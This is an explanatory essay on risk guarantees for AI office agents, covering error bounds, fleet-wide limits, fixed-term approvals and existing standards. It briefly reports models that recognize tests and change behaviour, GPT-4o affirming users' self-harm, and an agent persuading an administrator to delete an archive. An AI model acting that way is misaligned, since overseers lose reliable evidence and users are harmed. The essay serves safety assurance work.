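Suppose a misfiled email costs $2 to fix and the company accepts one error in 200 episodes. That makes five errors a day, at a cost of $10. A long-run average guarantee controls this cost, and the company can check it quickly. A week has 7,000 episodes and about 35 errors, enough to measure the error rate to within about 0.17 percentage points if the errors are independent.

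A long-run average permits bursts of errors, so the company also needs a limit on the risk in each episode, given what came before. It can't observe that risk directly, but it can watch for bursts. At a steady error rate of one in 200, a day with 15 or more errors would happen by chance only once in 12 or 13 years. Such a day is a good reason to pause the agent and look for a shared cause.

Even repairable errors can overwhelm the people who repair them. If a large firm ran 1,000 copies of an agent that together made 5,000 errors a day, and each repair took five minutes, the repairs would keep 52 people busy full time. A backlog could turn some repairable errors into permanent ones.

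### Irreversible actions and approval for a fixed term

For an agent that can wipe an archive, the most useful guarantee is a limit on the whole fleet's risk over a stated period. Suppose a supplier runs 1,000 copies and accepts a 1% chance that any of them wipes an archive this year. The fleet completes 365 million episodes a year, so if the episodes are independent, the risk in each must be below one in 36 billion. As with a single agent, the supplier would need about 300 years without a wiped archive to show this.

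It can instead list the few things that would have to go wrong. For example, it might estimate a 0.5% chance that a flaw in the shared permission system exposes an archive this year, a 0.3% chance that a customer's administrator grants too much access, and a 0.2% chance of a hardware fault. If these are the only ways to lose an archive, the union bound limits the fleet's risk to 1%, however many episodes it runs. The estimates may be wrong, but outsiders can examine and dispute each one.

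The supplier can also make the harm repairable by keeping backups that the agent can't reach. But a backup system can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose this happens about once in ten years, and the agent wipes the main archive about once in 100 years. The chance of permanently losing the data within ten years is about 3.6% if nobody ever checks the backups, but about 0.04% if someone tests and repairs them every month. Airplane manufacturers also schedule inspections to limit how long a hidden failure can last.

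A *fixed-term approval* makes such checks a condition of running the agent. The approval expires on a set date unless someone renews it based on new evidence. It states the risk limit for the term, the number of copies it covers and the changes that would end it early, such as a new model or access to a new tool. The evidence for renewal should include near misses. If the permission system blocked 40 deletion commands during the term, it worked, but a single flaw in it could have exposed an archive to deletion 40 times.

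Renewal, like refilling a risk budget every year, limits the risk within each term but not over the agent's lifetime. Its main benefit is that someone regularly has to decide whether to stop.

The right length for an approval term depends on how fast the risk could change and how much anyone knows about it. For new kinds of airplane systems, the FAA lets manufacturers start cautiously and relax their precautions as service data come in, for example by checking less often. A new agent could likewise start with one-month approvals.

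Terms can also grow for reasons unrelated to how quickly the risk is changing. The AI developer Anthropic (2026) reports, in its history of its own safety policy, that in 2024 it finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests, which is a worthwhile aim.

### Agents that learn at work

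Suppose the office agent updates itself every night from the day's corrections, and one update in ten would make it unsafe. An automatic check catches 99% of the unsafe ones. The chance that an unsafe update gets through on any single night is only 0.1%, but about 36 updates a year would be unsafe, and the chance that at least one of them gets through is 31%. The company needs a time-uniform bound, which limits the chance that *any* update ever makes the agent unsafe.

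It is often easier to stop the agent from learning at work. The company can instead collect corrections and release a new version every few months, each with its own approval. When a manufacturer modifies a certified airplane, it must at least assess how the change affects the existing safety assessment. Sometimes a statement that the old assessment still applies is enough, while a major redesign needs a new plan. An agent that learns every night would need 365 such assessments a year, compared with four for an agent with quarterly releases.

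If 1,000 copies share their updates, one bad lesson reaches all of them at once. The supplier can limit the damage from frequent faults by giving each update to ten copies for a day first, but this trial offers little protection against rare ones. If the ten copies run 10,000 episodes that day, a fault that causes a violation once in 1,000 episodes would cause about ten violations. A one-in-a-million fault would have only a 1% chance of appearing in the trial, and then a 63% chance of causing a violation on the full fleet's first day.

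An eventual guarantee is good enough only while violations are harmless, for example when the agent works on a copy of the records or a person approves every action. To know when it can safely end these precautions, the company still needs a bound on the time of the last violation.

The agent may also behave differently once the stage is over. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that some leading models can recognize a test and change their behaviour in response. When the evaluator Apollo Research saw this in Claude 4.6, it concluded that its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

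### Rules that software can enforce

A never-violate guarantee is realistic for a narrow rule that simple software can check. The office agent's $5,000 limit on unapproved payments to any one supplier is an example. A ledger records the total $T$ that the agent has paid to each supplier without approval, and it accepts a new payment $x$ only if

$$T + x \le 5{,}000.$$

The total starts at zero, and every payment the ledger accepts leaves it at or below $5,000. By induction, the total never exceeds $5,000. The proof requires no assumptions about the agent, which may be learning, under an attacker's control, or one of 1,000 copies.

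The ledger has to process payments one at a time. If the total is $4,000 and two copies check it at the same moment, each may find room for a $900 payment, and the two payments bring the total to $5,800.

The guarantee also covers only violations the ledger can detect. An agent that registers one supplier under two names can pay it $10,000. No program can reliably tell whether an email complies with a rule such as "never mislead a customer". The company should claim only that the ledger enforces the payment limit, not that the agent is safe.

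Design rules are also useful when nobody can justify a probability estimate. The FAA exempts emergency evacuation equipment from its general probability limits because too many factors affect an evacuation. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. For catastrophic failures, it adds to the probability limit a rule that no single failure, however improbable, may cause one. For the office agent, a similar rule would be that no single command, account or person can destroy both the archive and its backups.

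### Proofs, lifetime targets or measured rates

Supporters of proofs point out that nobody can test an agent in every situation. As Bengio and colleagues note, an evaluation that finds nothing wrong gives no guarantee. This argument is stronger for models that recognize when they are being tested. The proof about the ledger holds whether or not the agent detects that someone is watching, and for the billionth payment as well as the first.

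The most ambitious version of this approach is "guaranteed safe AI", a programme that David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. It combines a model of the world, a specification of unacceptable outcomes and a verifier that checks the AI's actions or whole policy against that specification. Bengio and colleagues, whose bound on harm belongs to this line of work, acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the programme can succeed. They also note that some of its guarantees might be probabilistic and hold only in the limit, so those guarantees could have the same gap as an eventual guarantee.

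Those who prefer lifetime targets care most about whether the disaster ever happens. According to Strigini and Wright, the failure probability required or claimed for some nuclear protection systems has been as low as one in a billion per demand, to make even one failure during the plant's life unlikely. A lifetime target makes developers count every copy and every year of service, while a low rate per use can hide the risk that builds up across them. Aviation shows that such targets can work in practice. The FAA has kept its probability limits since the 1970s because aircraft, with the help of fail-safe design, have remained acceptably safe in service.

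But aviation applies these numbers mainly to failures that engineers can treat statistically. For complex software that nobody can test exhaustively, manufacturers rely on a disciplined development process to reduce errors. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to quantify the flight crew's mistakes. An agent that reads messages and decides what to do is more like the crew than a mechanical part such as a pump.

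There is a good argument that only measured rates are available. Casper and Mindermann conclude that established evaluation methods can't estimate a model's worst-case risks with high confidence. Careful assessment can also be badly wrong, whereas a measured rate at least describes something that happened. Strigini and Wright mention several complex systems that failed on first use, including the Ariane V rocket, whose chance of failing on that mission turned out to be 100%.

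Testing may miss a model's most harmful behaviour, so the worst that testers find is only a lower limit on the harm it might do. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how strongly GPT-4o tended to agree with its users, and the model later affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

Much of this disagreement disappears once the company matches the guarantee to the violation. Measured rates are enough for misfiled emails, proof is available for the payment limit, and a target for the whole fleet makes sense for the archive. Irreversible harms that no simple program can block, such as an agent persuading an administrator to delete the archive by hand, are harder because neither a proof nor a long enough record is available. The company can remove the opportunity, for example by requiring two administrators, or use fewer copies and shorter terms.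 Otherwise it has to accept a risk that nobody can estimate with much confidence.

### Hazards that the agent did not create

One objection to lifetime bounds is that some hazards don't come from the agent. If fire or flood has a steady chance of destroying the archive every year, the archive will almost surely be lost eventually, with or without an agent. In that case, no bound below 100% on the chance of ever losing it can hold.

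A common reply is to limit only the risk that the agent adds. This works for a finite period but fails completely for an endless one. Suppose other hazards destroy the archive at a rate $b$ per year and the agent does so at a rate $a$, independently. By year $T$, the agent has raised the chance of loss by

$$e^{-bT}\left(1-e^{-aT}\right).$$

If both rates are one in 1,000, the added risk is about 1% after ten years, peaks at 25% after about 700 years, then falls to 0.005% by year 10,000 and approaches zero as $T$ grows. Over infinite time, even an agent that wipes the archive on its first day adds no risk, because the archive would have been lost anyway.

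A lifetime bound can avoid this problem by limiting what the agent does instead of what happens to the archive. Outside events may even help, because they can end the agent's service before it does any harm. If the company retires the agent at a rate of 10% a year and the agent wipes the archive at a rate of one in 1,000 a year, the chance that it ever does so is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001+0.1} \approx 1\%.$$

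Such a bound still depends on the permission system and the hardware working for as long as the agent runs. It is much easier to argue that they will work for the next year than forever, so a bound over a finite period is the better choice in practice.

Measuring added risk also requires choosing what to compare the agent with. If the agent replaces a clerk who would have a one in 500 chance of wiping the archive each year, it halves the risk. If the customer would otherwise buy an equally dangerous agent from a competitor, the added risk is zero. Ten suppliers could all make that second comparison, and all their customers would still be in danger.

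Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows a similar comparison with other developers' AI systems, but with two restrictions. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the total. If the comparison is a major factor in a decision to proceed, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report that makes the case. Publishing the absolute risk is the more important restriction, because outsiders can then make their own comparison.

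### Choosing a flattering unit

Measuring risk by time seems to stop developers from splitting episodes to make each one look safer, and the International Federation of Airworthiness argues that, of the usual units for accident rates, time of exposure relates best to people's lives. But an hourly figure can also make a system look safer than it is. The website MathPages explains that the FAA calculates a failure's hourly figure by dividing its average probability per flight by the length of the flight. If a system has a one in 100 million chance of failing catastrophically at each landing, its hourly figure on ten-hour flights is one in a billion, which meets the limit, but on one-hour flights it is ten times too high.

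The choice of unit matters even more for AI agents because their speed varies so much. An agent on faster chips might do ten times as many tasks an hour, with the same risk per task but ten times the risk per hour. An agent that is mostly idle can look very safe when risk is measured per hour, even if each task is risky.

A per-episode bound isn't enough on its own, because a developer can make it look better by dividing the work into shorter episodes. Requiring the developer to also state how many episodes the bound covers mostly solves this problem, since splitting the work doesn't change the expected number of violations.

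A developer could still loosen a limit on irreversible harm by dividing its fleet. If every monthly version gets its own 1% allowance, the limits for one year add up to 12%. The limit should therefore cover all versions and copies together, and someone other than the developer should decide what it applies to.

### What existing standards limit

Four current standards and commitments differ greatly in what they limit:

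| Document | What it requires for the worst harms | Unit | Reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA rule and guidance | Each catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable" | Lifetime of all airplanes of a type, plus a guideline per flight hour | When the design changes |
| EU code of practice | The provider must judge the risk acceptable by its own criteria | No common number | At least every 12 months |
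| Anthropic policy | A "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, as a recommendation for the industry | No number | Every 3 to 6 months |
| Singapore Consensus | None, but it calls for agreed risk thresholds | No number | None |

Only the aviation standard has a lifetime limit. An FAA regulation (2024) defines an extremely improbable failure in words, as one not expected to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes of a type. The accompanying guidance, which isn't legally binding, gives the figure of one in a billion per flight hour.

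That figure goes back to the Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They set a limit of one such accident in ten million flight hours for all system failures combined. Because adding up every hazard was impractical, they assumed that an airplane had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one in a billion flight hours.

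A failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour has a 1% chance of happening in ten million hours. If 5,000 airplanes of one type each fly 60,000 hours, the chance rises to 26%. With 100 such kinds of failure, all at the limit, about 30 catastrophes would occur. Meeting the hourly limit therefore doesn't guarantee that a large fleet will meet the lifetime requirement. A manufacturer could also meet the hourly limit more easily by splitting one kind of failure into two, each with its own share. The FAA warns that meeting the limit isn't sufficient on its own, and that the limit isn't a target for accident rates.

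If 1,000 office agents ran around the clock, the same hourly limit would allow a 0.9% chance a year of each kind of catastrophe. That is close to the supplier's 1% limit, but with 100 kinds, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be 58%.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer estimates the probability and severity of each major risk, but may give these estimates in words such as "unlikely". A 1% risk per year and a 1% risk per use could both be called "unlikely", although they are very different. Each developer also sets its own measurable risk tiers based on its models' capabilities and adds a safety margin.

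Even so, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the duty to estimate risk as a major advance, because companies typically only compare test results with capability thresholds. Developers who sign the code must review their safety framework at least once a year, and sooner after some serious incidents. If they find a risk unacceptable, they must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model. This resembles approval with renewal, except that the developer makes the judgement and the approval does not expire.

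Anthropic's policy comes closer to a fleet-wide assessment. Its regular risk reports cover all the company's publicly released models. Anthropic says the reports quantify risk, but the policy doesn't specify a unit or a maximum. It also states that the company can't make guarantees when attackers keep adapting. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. That may be true, but a review protects people less if an unfavourable result doesn't automatically stop anything.

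The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats practical thresholds for unacceptable risk as an unsolved research problem. A companion report on agents lists ten principles, including giving an agent no more access than it needs, checking it while it runs and being able to interrupt it. A company could apply these three to its office agent before researchers agree on a threshold.

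The EU chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed there would be only about 5 to 15 such developers. It doesn't cover systems that other companies build with those models. A company that builds an office agent on someone else's model therefore has to choose its own limit, period and unit.
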